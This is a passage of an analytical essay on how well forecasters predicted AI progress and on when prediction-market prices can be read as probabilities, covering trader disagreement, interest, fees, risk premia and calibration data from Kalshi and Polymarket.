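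But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022. If they depended on nothing else, they amount to a single question, and the odds become about one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. The truth must lie between this case and full independence. The superforecasters were probably too cautious about AI, but the evidence is much weaker than four independent misses would be.

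Although the experts did better on AI, they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 of the tournament's questions. The most and least accurate groups of experts and superforecasters differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

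Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

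The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, didn't beat either of them. Part of the reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which left skilled forecasters little to add. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

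*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters. Both groups underestimated progress, and the actual results were "in the far right tail of their predicted distributions". One of his benchmarks, MATH, is also in the tournament, so the two results partly reflect the same underestimate.

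### The survey of 2025

The forecasters in the next large test already knew about ChatGPT and its successors. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a project that publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers and followers to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The respondents were very different from the superforecasters of 2022. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

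| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
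| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This is a good record on benchmarks. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and especially Cybench. A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and their explanations suggest why the Cybench forecast was too low. Some said the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Many expected laboratories to hide high scores, because a model that is good at hacking contests would attract scrutiny.

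The starting values also caused problems. OpenAI announced o3 as the survey was starting, which raised the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7 per cent and the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent, but some respondents still reasoned from the old scores. The 24 per cent also came from OpenAI's own testing, whereas Epoch AI's tests decided the FrontierMath question, and o3 scored at most 18.7 per cent on those.

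Respondents did worst on revenue. Their $4.7 billion baseline was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Correcting the baseline would still have left many forecasts too low, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew about 4.8 times. They also overestimated by a factor of three how much the public would worry about technology.

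The survey also invited respondents to give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer, and more than a third did so on each question. If respondents were calibrated, about 80 per cent of these ranges should contain the true value. By Epoch AI's counts, 81 per cent of the ranges for the five benchmarks combined did, with a low of 70 per cent for Cybench and a high of 87 per cent for SWE-bench Verified. For revenue and public concern together, only 65 per cent did. Respondents were therefore roughly calibrated on benchmarks overall, but overconfident about revenue and public concern.

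That conclusion is fragile, though, because the 906 ranges were tested against only seven outcomes. Every revenue range was scored against the same $30.4 billion, so one extraordinary year at two companies could make dozens of people look overconfident. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent after publishing, and the hit rate for that benchmark may still use the old figure.

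The survey also asked about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, and 65 per cent that it would do the same for model autonomy. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30 per cent. All three ratings went up. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.) The first two forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent, but only slightly above it. The Brier score for the three is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are far too few to judge calibration. The reasons for the low CBRN forecast are more informative than the score. Many respondents didn't expect models to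 give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons, and OpenAI later judged that they could.

### LEAP so far

Most of LEAP's questions are about future dates, but one forecast has already turned out much too low. In the fourth survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

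This is a real miss, but the benchmark is tiny. The hard section had 15 problems, according to a reader's comment below the post. When the panelists answered, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The median expert expected about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. A model that solves such problems 20 per cent of the time would get five or more out of 15 right in about one attempt in six. The question also resolves on the best score, so later, worse results can't cancel a lucky one.

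The forecasts of METR's time horizon look better, although they don't resolve until the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts, at an 80 per cent success rate, of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. From the spring record of 1.5 hours, these imply a doubling every seven or eight months. The Mythos preview, at 3.1 hours, had already passed the public's median in May and was within 25 minutes of the other two. With more than seven months left, all three medians looked likely to be too low. But a calibrated forecaster's median should be too low half of the time, so a result above it is weak evidence of poor calibration. A result above the high end of the panelists' ranges would be stronger evidence.

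METR's measurements are also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at the success rate used in METR's headline chart. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy". A difference between 3.1 and 3.4 hours therefore means little, even though panelists' forecasts will be scored against the number METR publishes.

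### Whether to raise every forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute concludes from the coding result that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, and cites the 2022 tournament in support. A natural next step is to raise any published forecast about AI.

The AI Digest survey can be used to test this. Suppose a reader in early 2025 had known how low the 2022 forecasts would turn out to be, and had added ten percentage points to the median forecast for each of the four benchmarks that use a percentage. This would have reduced the error from 20 points to 10 on Cybench and from 13 to about 3 on OSWorld, but increased it from 7 to 17 on SWE-bench Verified and from less than 1 to 9 on FrontierMath. The largest error would have fallen from 20 points to 17, but the average would have barely changed, from 10.1 to 9.8, because the respondents had already taken the earlier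 surprises into account.

Other forecasters also seem to have underestimated recent AI progress. In a study of Anthropic's internal data published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (summarised in Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. His forecast looks too low, though its upper end matches the lower end of METR's range, which is 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders also can't check METR's estimate very well, because Anthropic had the right to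 censor confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Some well-known forecasters have erred the other way. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human thinking in many fields by 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the project graded its forecast in February 2026, put actual progress at about two-thirds of the expected pace, and moved its likely date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Raising the original forecast would have made it less accurate. Nine months later Zvi read METR's study as showing progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. So the direction of the error depends on the date and on what one measures.

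Measures of practical work can show different progress from benchmarks at the same time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that its models complete 80 per cent of the time. That length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. He has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so the two findings may partly reflect differences between the companies. METR warns that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks and could overstate the real improvement.

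For questions about society, "raise the forecast" may not even have a clear meaning. In the same survey as the coding question, the median LEAP expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7 per cent of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040. It isn't obvious whether faster AI progress than the experts expect would raise or lower that share. Some panelists expected companies to replace junior staff with AI tools, which would lower it. A reader who wants to correct the forecast has to decide how AI affects hiring, which the experts' record on mathematics benchmarks doesn't show.

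The people who underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture in their climate forecasts, so they did not underrate new technology in general. One possible explanation is that developers can improve software and release it within months, while hydrogen plants take years to finance and build. If so, AI-related forecasts about household robots or power stations for data centres may also be too optimistic.

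A correction is easier to defend if it is limited to general panels of experts or superforecasters predicting an AI benchmark a year or two ahead. For those forecasts, the record supports giving high scores more weight than the panel does. It also supports checking the panel's median against a simple extension of the trend, which was at least as accurate as the pooled forecasts of 2022 and which some Cybench respondents neglected. The evidence on revenue comes from a single year, and the only result on public opinion supports a downward correction.

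The record is even less help in choosing between long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance. Short-run accuracy doesn't seem to be associated with any particular long-range view, at least in samples of this size.

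*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. That would supply the hundreds of resolved questions needed to judge calibration, although many of their outcomes would still be correlated. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent.

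## When a contract price equals a probability

Anyone who reads a contract's price as a probability relies on an argument with four steps:

1. Traders know something about the event.
2. They bet on what they know, because a wrong price offers a profit.
3. Their bets move the price until nobody expects to gain from another one.
4. The price at that point is the chance of the event.

For a die roll, a contract's price should equal the probability of the outcome. If a contract pays a dollar when the die shows six and costs 10 cents, a buyer expects to gain almost 7 cents. At 25 cents, everyone would rather buy "No". Trading stops only at about 17 cents, which matches the one-in-six chance of a six. An AI contract is more complicated because nobody knows the true chance and traders disagree about it. Some contracts also lock up money for years, and a dollar may not be worth the same after AGI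 arrives.

### What traders know

Averaging many opinions gives a good estimate if their errors are unrelated and cancel out. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) describes a market of this kind, where each trader's estimate is the true probability plus their own random error. If a hundred traders are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points, with independent errors, their average will typically be wrong by 1 point.

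People who trade AI contracts probably read the same leaderboards and newsletters, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation is 0.25, the average of a hundred opinions is typically wrong by about 5 points, and adding a million more traders would barely reduce that error. A price can therefore be a poor forecast even when it perfectly summarises traders' beliefs.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also sketch a market in which nobody has private information. Traders share an opinion, bet for fun and look for the cheapest way to bet, so the price settles at that shared opinion. If fans all want to back one side, the price will move towards their favourite unless someone is willing to take the other side for profit. An AI contract with a few hundred dollars of trading may not have such a trader.

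### When traders disagree

The five people from the first section, who put the chance of an event at 10, 20, 20, 60 and 70 per cent, show the problem with the third step. If each has $100 and is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected profit, each will stake all of it on whichever side they think is underpriced.

At a price of 36 cents, the average belief of all five traders, the two optimists want 556 "Yes" contracts between them and the three pessimists want 469 "No" contracts. Every "Yes" needs a matching "No", so the optimists bid the price up. At 40 cents both sides want exactly 500, and trading stops because the traders have run out of money, although all five still expect a profit. For example, one of the people who said 20 per cent has paid 60 cents for a "No" contract that she thinks is worth 80.

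Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, works out what a price reveals about the beliefs of traders like these. If the price of "Yes" is *q* and a share *s* of the traders think the chance is higher than *q*, then with a dollar each they buy *s*/*q* "Yes" contracts per trader in the market. The rest buy (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*) "No" contracts. The market clears only when these two numbers are equal, which requires *s* = *q*. So at a price of 20 cents, 20 per cent of the traders believe the chance is above 20 per cent, and the other 80 per cent believe it is below.

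This leaves a lot of room for the average belief. It is lowest if the 80 per cent of traders below the price are certain that the event won't happen and the other 20 per cent are barely above the price, at a belief of 20 per cent. The average is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. It is highest if the pessimists are just below 20 per cent and the optimists are certain that the event will happen, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1, or 36 per cent. For any price *q*:

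*q*² < average belief < 2*q* − *q*²

In June 2026 Kalshi's traders priced an announcement of AGI before 2029 at 64 cents. Under Manski's assumptions, the average probability they assigned to it could have been anywhere from 41 to 87 per cent.

Manski shows that the bounds still hold if traders partly update their beliefs towards the price. A trader who sees a price of 20 cents and moves her belief part of the way towards it stays on the same side of 20 per cent and makes the same bet. Unequal budgets matter more, because if optimists have more money, *s* is the share of the money bet on "Yes", and the bounds apply to the average belief weighted by budget. In each of these cases, the price doesn't show how much the traders disagree.

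Manski suggests asking people for their probabilities directly and paying them by a scoring rule that rewards honesty, much as FRI does with its expert panel.

### Cautious traders

Few people would stake everything they have on a contract they think is a cent too cheap, as Manski's traders do. Wolfers and Zitzewitz instead model more cautious traders, who decide how much to stake. In their simplest case, traders have log utility, which means they value each doubling of their wealth equally. Losing everything would be infinitely bad for them, so they never stake it all.

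Suppose a trader with wealth *y* believes that the chance is *p*, and buys *x* contracts at price *q*. She ends up with *y* + *x*(1 − *q*) if the event happens and *y* − *xq* if it doesn't. She chooses *x* to maximise

*p* log[*y* + *x*(1 − *q*)] + (1 − *p*) log[*y* − *xq*]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*x* = *y*(*p* − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

A negative *x* means she buys "No". Her bet is proportional to her wealth and to the gap between her belief and the price. Purchases of "Yes" and "No" must balance, so the traders' values of *x* add up to zero, and so does the sum of *y*(*p* − *q*). The price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

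With $100 each and log utility, the five traders would settle at 36 cents instead of 40. If the trader who believes 70 per cent had $1,000, the price would be 58 cents, although three of the five think the chance is 20 per cent or less. Wolfers and Zitzewitz see a possible benefit in weighting beliefs by wealth, since people who forecast well may become richer over time and gain more influence. But that takes a long series of settled bets. Contracts on AGI have so far given traders few chances to win or lose, so a rich optimist in those markets may have made the money in something unrelated.

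Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated markets for traders with other degrees of caution, with beliefs spread evenly over 10 percentage points. Prices were typically within a point of the average belief, though the gaps were larger when traders were risk-neutral. Widening the spread to 20 points increased the gaps, but they stayed small for traders with ordinary levels of caution.

When traders are risk-neutral, the price depends on the spread of their beliefs as well as the average. If beliefs run evenly from 15 to 25 per cent, Manski's condition gives a price of about 23 cents. If they run evenly from 0 to 40 per cent, the price is about 29 cents, although the average belief is 20 per cent in both cases. Traders who are less risk-averse than log utility implies push prices towards 50 cents. This is one explanation for the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost more than their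 true frequency justifies. Very cautious traders push prices towards zero or a dollar, because they bet seriously only when their beliefs are far from the price.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prices with people's stated beliefs. An online contest asked players for the probability that each team would win in four seasons of American football, with an average of 1,320 answers per game. Market prices were close to the average answer, and where they differed, the prices were more extreme, as expected if traders are cautious. Wolfers and Zitzewitz left out the 40 per cent of players who often answered 0 or 100 per cent, which made the remaining beliefs less spread out, but they report that this changed little. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls showed that about 62 per cent of people thought he was the more likely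 winner. For every combination of caution and belief pattern that Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, an average belief between 54 and 59 per cent fitted both the price and the polls.

Manski suggested that his assumptions might be a best case for prediction markets, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz call them the worst case. Wolfers and Zitzewitz are more convincing on football and elections, because people don't usually stake their whole budget on a tiny edge and their opinions aren't all at the extremes. Their argument is weaker for AGI. They warn that prices can stray further from the average belief when beliefs are very spread out or fall into two camps, and opinion about AI is often like that, as it was among FRI's experts when they forecast the Millennium Prize Problems.

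Very low prices are also hard to interpret. Manski's bounds are narrow in percentage points but wide relative to the price. At a price of 2 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.04 per cent to almost 4 per cent, so the price doesn't show whether traders on average see a remote possibility or a 1-in-25 risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz likewise found the largest gaps between price and average belief near zero and a dollar. At 50 cents, Manski's bounds run from 25 to 75 per cent, but the price equals the average belief if opinions are symmetrical.

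### Why prices can move too little on news

Traders' limited money also affects how prices respond to news. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) models risk-neutral traders who start with different opinions but agree on what any piece of news means. Each trader updates correctly, but the price moves less than any of them would think justified.

Suppose good news raises the price of "Yes". Optimists can now buy fewer contracts with the same money, while pessimists can buy more because "No" has become cheaper. For the two sides to match again, some people who were betting on "No" have to switch to "Yes", so the price of "Yes" must stay low enough to attract them. The trader who is undecided between the two sides sets the price, and that trader is now someone who was more pessimistic to begin with.

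The size of the effect is easy to work out if original opinions range evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio of the news, which is how much more probable the news is if the event will happen than if it won't. By Manski's argument, a share *q* of the traders bet on "Yes" at the new price *q*. The undecided trader is therefore the one whose original belief was 1 − *q*, and whose original odds were (1 − *q*)/*q*. The news multiplies her odds by *L*, and she is undecided because the result equals the odds in the price:

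*L*(1 − *q*)/*q* = *q*/(1 − *q*)

So the odds implied by the price are the square root of *L*. Before the news, *L* is 1 and the price is 50 cents. News with a likelihood ratio of 4 should move an observer who started at 50 per cent to odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, but the price rises only to odds of 2 to 1, or 67 cents. The log odds have moved half as far as the evidence warrants. If the traders' original opinions were clustered tightly enough around 50 per cent for the log odds to move four-fifths as far as warranted, the price would reach 75 cents.

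Caution reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With log utility and the same even spread of opinions, the price in this example rises to 72 cents, which is exactly the average of the traders' updated beliefs, as it must be under Wolfers and Zitzewitz's result. The price is still below 80 cents because traders who were almost certain beforehand barely change their minds, and because the pessimists lose some of their bets only when the contract pays out, not when the good news arrives.

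Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the effect would disappear for a wide range of news if a platform capped the number of contracts each trader could buy rather than the money each could spend, because a price rise would then not shrink the optimists' holdings. They also find that after the first, muted move, the price tends to keep moving in the same direction as more information arrives.

A jump in an AI contract's price from 50 to 67 cents after a model launch may therefore reflect stronger evidence than it appears to. If the price is read as a probability, the move implies a likelihood ratio of 2, but the ratio in the example was 4. This analysis assumes that the traders and their money stay the same. If the launch brings in new money from people excited by the news, the price can easily overshoot instead.

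### Money locked up for years

A "Yes" and a "No" contract together cost a dollar and pay a dollar. If they pay out in four years, whoever holds the pair has made an interest-free loan. The lost interest hardly matters for a contract that ends next week, but over several years it can keep a price wrong even when everyone knows it is wrong.

Suppose an event is impossible, and a trader can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere. A "No" contract that is certain to pay a dollar in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴ dollars to her today, or 85.5 cents, so she won't pay more than that. At that price, "Yes" costs 14.5 cents, and nobody has a reason to push it lower. Someone who read the "Yes" price as a probability would then give the event a 14.5 per cent chance, even though no trader expects it to happen.

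She could sell before the four years are up, but this doesn't help if other traders can also earn 4 per cent elsewhere. To match that return, she has to sell the contract after one year for 88.9 cents, which is what a buyer would pay for a dollar three years away. She does better by selling early only if the price of "Yes" falls faster than it would from the passage of time alone.

The same calculation applies when the event is possible. If a dollar on the payment date is worth *d* dollars today, a risk-neutral trader who thinks the event has probability *p* will pay up to *pd* for "Yes" and up to (1 − *p*)*d* for "No". If she thinks the chance is 30 per cent, she buys "Yes" below 25.6 cents and "No" only when "Yes" costs more than 40.2 cents. At any price in between, she leaves her money in the bank.

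Some platforms pay interest on open positions, which shrinks this gap. Kalshi pays 3.5 per cent a year on cash and positions to eligible users in the United States whose average monthly balance is at least $250. A trader who could earn 4 per cent elsewhere therefore loses only about half a percentage point a year. She would pay up to $(1.035/1.04)⁴, or 98.1 cents, for the certain "No" contract, so "Yes" on the impossible event could stay at only about 2 cents. However, Kalshi can change its rate at any time, and the rate was 4.05 per cent when it announced the scheme. A trader who doubts that the current rate will last four years should pay less for "No".

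Polymarket has paid 4 per cent on some positions "to keep long-term pricing accurate". As of March 2026, its list of eligible events contained thirteen political and geopolitical questions, such as the 2028 presidential election and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, but none about AI. The full 14.5 cents therefore applied to an AI contract on Polymarket, unless the outside rate was different.

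All these calculations depend on the outside interest rate. At 2 per cent a year, the contract on the impossible event four years away could trade as high as 7.6 cents, and at 6 per cent it could trade as high as 20.8 cents. If AI raised interest rates, the prices of long-dated AI contracts would become less informative about probabilities for this reason alone.

### Fees

Fees keep traders from correcting small errors, so they add a band around the price within which nobody bothers to trade. Both big platforms charge most when an outcome is uncertain:

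fee per contract = rate × *q*(1 − *q*)

Polymarket's fee rate for technology contracts has been 0.05 since it changed its fees on 20 November 2026. It charges this only to takers, who accept an existing offer, and not to makers, who post the offers. A taker buying 100 contracts pays $1.25 in fees at a price of 50 cents each, $1.05 at 30 cents and 5 cents at 1 cent. Kalshi charges takers a rate of 0.07, or at most 1.75 cents a contract, according to River Markets, a commercial guide to the platforms. Some Kalshi markets also charge makers, at a rate of 0.0175, according to the trade publication InGame.

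At a price of 30 cents, Kalshi's taker fee is about 1.5 cents. A trader who expects to hold the contract until it settles should therefore buy "Yes" only if she thinks the probability is above about 31.5 per cent, and "No" only if she thinks it is below about 28.5 per cent. On Polymarket, the limits are about 31 and 29 per cent. A trader who plans to sell early may have to pay the fee twice, which widens the range in which neither trade is worthwhile.

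These fees are small compared with the effect of a four-year wait, and they shrink further as the contract price nears 0 or 100 cents. Kalshi used to charge makers a flat quarter of a cent per contract in some markets, which InGame points out was a quarter of the stake for someone buying at 1 cent. Under the current formula, the fee is less than 2 per cent of that stake. So when an AI outcome that seems close to impossible costs 10 cents, fees do little to explain the price.

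### What a dollar is worth if AGI arrives

Even with patient traders and no fees, a price can differ from the probability because a dollar is worth more in some outcomes than in others. Economists call this gap a risk premium. Wolfers and Zitzewitz exclude it by assuming that the event affects a trader's wealth only through her bet. That is reasonable for most football matches, but someone who thinks AGI would transform the economy should expect it to affect her wealth even if she doesn't bet on it.

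Let *m* be the worth of a dollar to a trader if AGI arrives, relative to its worth if it doesn't. She buys a small number of "Yes" contracts at price *q*. With probability *p* she gains 1 − *q* dollars, each worth *m*, and with probability 1 − *p* she loses *q* dollars, each worth 1. She is indifferent when the two sides balance:

*pm*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*

Solving for the price gives

*q* = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

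Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving, and a dollar will be worth half as much to her if it does. She will pay up to 0.15/0.85, or about 18 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives. With the same belief, she will pay up to 0.60/1.30, or about 46 cents, if a dollar will be worth twice as much to her. Ottaviani and Sørensen's more general model has the same condition, with *m* as the ratio between the value of an extra dollar in the two outcomes.

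We can't infer *m* from the price alone, and people can reasonably disagree about whether *m* is above or below 1. Under log utility, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, so *m* is 0.5 for an investor who expects AGI to double her wealth and 2 for a translator who expects it to halve hers. The translator might buy "Yes" as insurance even at a price above the probability she assigns to AGI, much as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The price will tend to understate traders' belief in AGI if most of them are investors with AI shares, and to overstate it if most are insuring their jobs.

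To get from a price back to a probability, rearrange the formula:

*p* = *q* / [*q* + *m*(1 − *q*)]

A price of 30 cents then implies a 46 per cent chance if *m* is 0.5, and 18 per cent if *m* is 2. The event in the resolution rule determines which value of *m* makes sense. A contract on the best AI model next month shouldn't need much correction, since few people other than employees and shareholders of the companies involved have wealth that depends on which one leads the leaderboard. Kalshi's AGI contract pays out on an announcement, and if companies mostly announce AGI for publicity, the announcement may change a trader's finances very little. A contract on AI outperforming most professionals would need a larger correction.

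If AI killed everyone, nobody could collect or spend the dollar, so *m* would be zero and the formula would give a price of zero at any probability short of certainty. Someone who thought extinction was 40 per cent likely would still have no reason to buy "Yes". A price above zero wouldn't show that traders were worried, either. With four years to go and no interest, "Yes" could stay at several cents because betting against it would earn too little to be worthwhile. The problem is less extreme for a disaster that people survive, but traders would still have to wonder whether the platform would be there to pay them. Probabilities for such events have to come from forecasters who don't depend on the payout.

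### A one-month contract and a five-year one

The table shows which beliefs are consistent with a price of 20 cents for an AI contract when each correction is applied alone. It assumes that money could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere.

| Correction | Contract ending in one month | Contract ending in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among risk-neutral traders (average belief, Manski's bounds) | 4% to 36% | 4% to 36% |
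| Waiting for the money, no interest on positions | 19.7% to 20.1% | 2.7% to 24.3% |
| Waiting for the money, 3.5% interest as on Kalshi | About 20% | 18.0% to 20.5% |
| Kalshi's taker fee | 18.9% to 21.1% | 18.9% to 21.1% |
| A dollar worth between half and twice as much if the event happens | Rarely relevant | 11% to 33% |

The bounds for disagreement are the same in both columns, but they describe extreme patterns of belief. Traders in a contract on next month's leaderboard can all see the current scores, so their beliefs are probably closer together and the price should be near their average. They lose almost nothing by waiting for the payout, and fees make the price imprecise by only about a point. The amount of trading and the traders' likely knowledge therefore matter more than these effects in judging whether 20 cents is a good estimate.

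Anyone interpreting the price of a five-year contract on AGI should first check whether the platform pays interest, and then consider *m*. The two corrections interact. If the platform pays no interest, a trader who expects to be twice as rich if AGI arrives will not trade at 20 cents if she believes the probability is anywhere from about 5 to 39 per cent. With Kalshi's 3.5 per cent interest, that range narrows to between 31 and 34 per cent. Interest makes the price a much more precise measure of her belief, but the price is still more than 10 points too low.

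## How accurate market prices have been

The corrections for disagreement, waiting, fees and risk come from theory, and they don't all move a price in the same direction. Researchers test whether real prices need correcting by taking all the contracts that traded at, say, 20 cents and counting how many paid out. Kalshi and Polymarket have settled hundreds of thousands of contracts, enough to do this for sport, elections and the weather, but far fewer contracts about AI have settled.

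### Prices and frequencies on two platforms

In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) used 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on the two platforms, up to the end of 2025. Le grouped Kalshi's trades by subject, time to closing and size, dropped prices below 5 or above 95 cents, and compared the remaining prices with the outcomes.

Outside politics, Kalshi's prices were about right on average when read as probabilities. Contracts that traded at 75 cents paid out about 89 per cent of the time in politics, 78 per cent in sport, 77 in finance, 75 in cryptocurrency prices, 74 in entertainment and 69 in weather. Across all prices, the average gap between price and payout frequency was 11.7 percentage points in politics and between 0.7 and 2.2 points in the other five subjects.

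Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so Le also fitted a line to each group of trades. The line uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which are zero at 50 per cent and grow without limit towards 0 and 100:

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price

If prices match frequencies, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. A slope above 1 indicates the favourite-longshot bias, in which prices are too close to 50 cents, so contracts at 70 cents pay out more than 70 per cent of the time and contracts at 30 cents less than 30 per cent. A slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme. The intercept shows whether "Yes" generally costs too much or too little.

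| Subject (Kalshi) | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

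Most slopes rise with the time left until expiry, but the slope for entertainment is near 1 even beyond a month. Le notes that the general pattern agrees with Page and Clemen, who found in 2013 that the favourite-longshot bias gets worse further from expiry. Some of this is expected, since few traders will tie up money for months to correct a slightly overpriced longshot.

Le guesses that politics is so different because people with strong opposing convictions bet against each other and hold the price near the middle. Large trades seem to make this problem worse. Among Kalshi's political trades, the slope was 1.19 for single-contract trades and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that big bettors know more. On Polymarket the gap was smaller and could easily be zero.

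These slopes are much less certain than they would be if the 353 million trades were independent. Thousands of people may trade the same contract, but it has only one outcome, and Kalshi's political trades came from just 850 events. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold, and roughly half of the variation in slopes was noise. The excess in politics remains after this correction, but a difference like that between 1.20 and 1.09 may be noise.

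Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50 cents, with an average slope of 1.45. But for trades made more than a month before closing, its slope was only 1.08, compared with 1.73 on Kalshi. These longer horizons matter most for AI, because nearly all the interesting AI contracts have more than a month to run.

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and ice hockey. Between about four hours and half an hour before the market closed, prices closely matched how often the outcomes occurred. They did not in the last ten minutes, when hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out. Moshrefi suggests that traders on the losing side pay too much to hedge their positions.

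Part of the effect may come from sorting trades by a closing time that nobody knew in advance. If the trailing hockey team equalises late, the game goes into overtime and the market closes later, so trades made before the equaliser may no longer fall in the last ten minutes before closing. The trades left in that group are mostly from games where the trailing team lost. The same problem would affect any AI contract that closes as soon as the event happens, because its "time to expiry" depends partly on the outcome.

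### Correcting a price with past results

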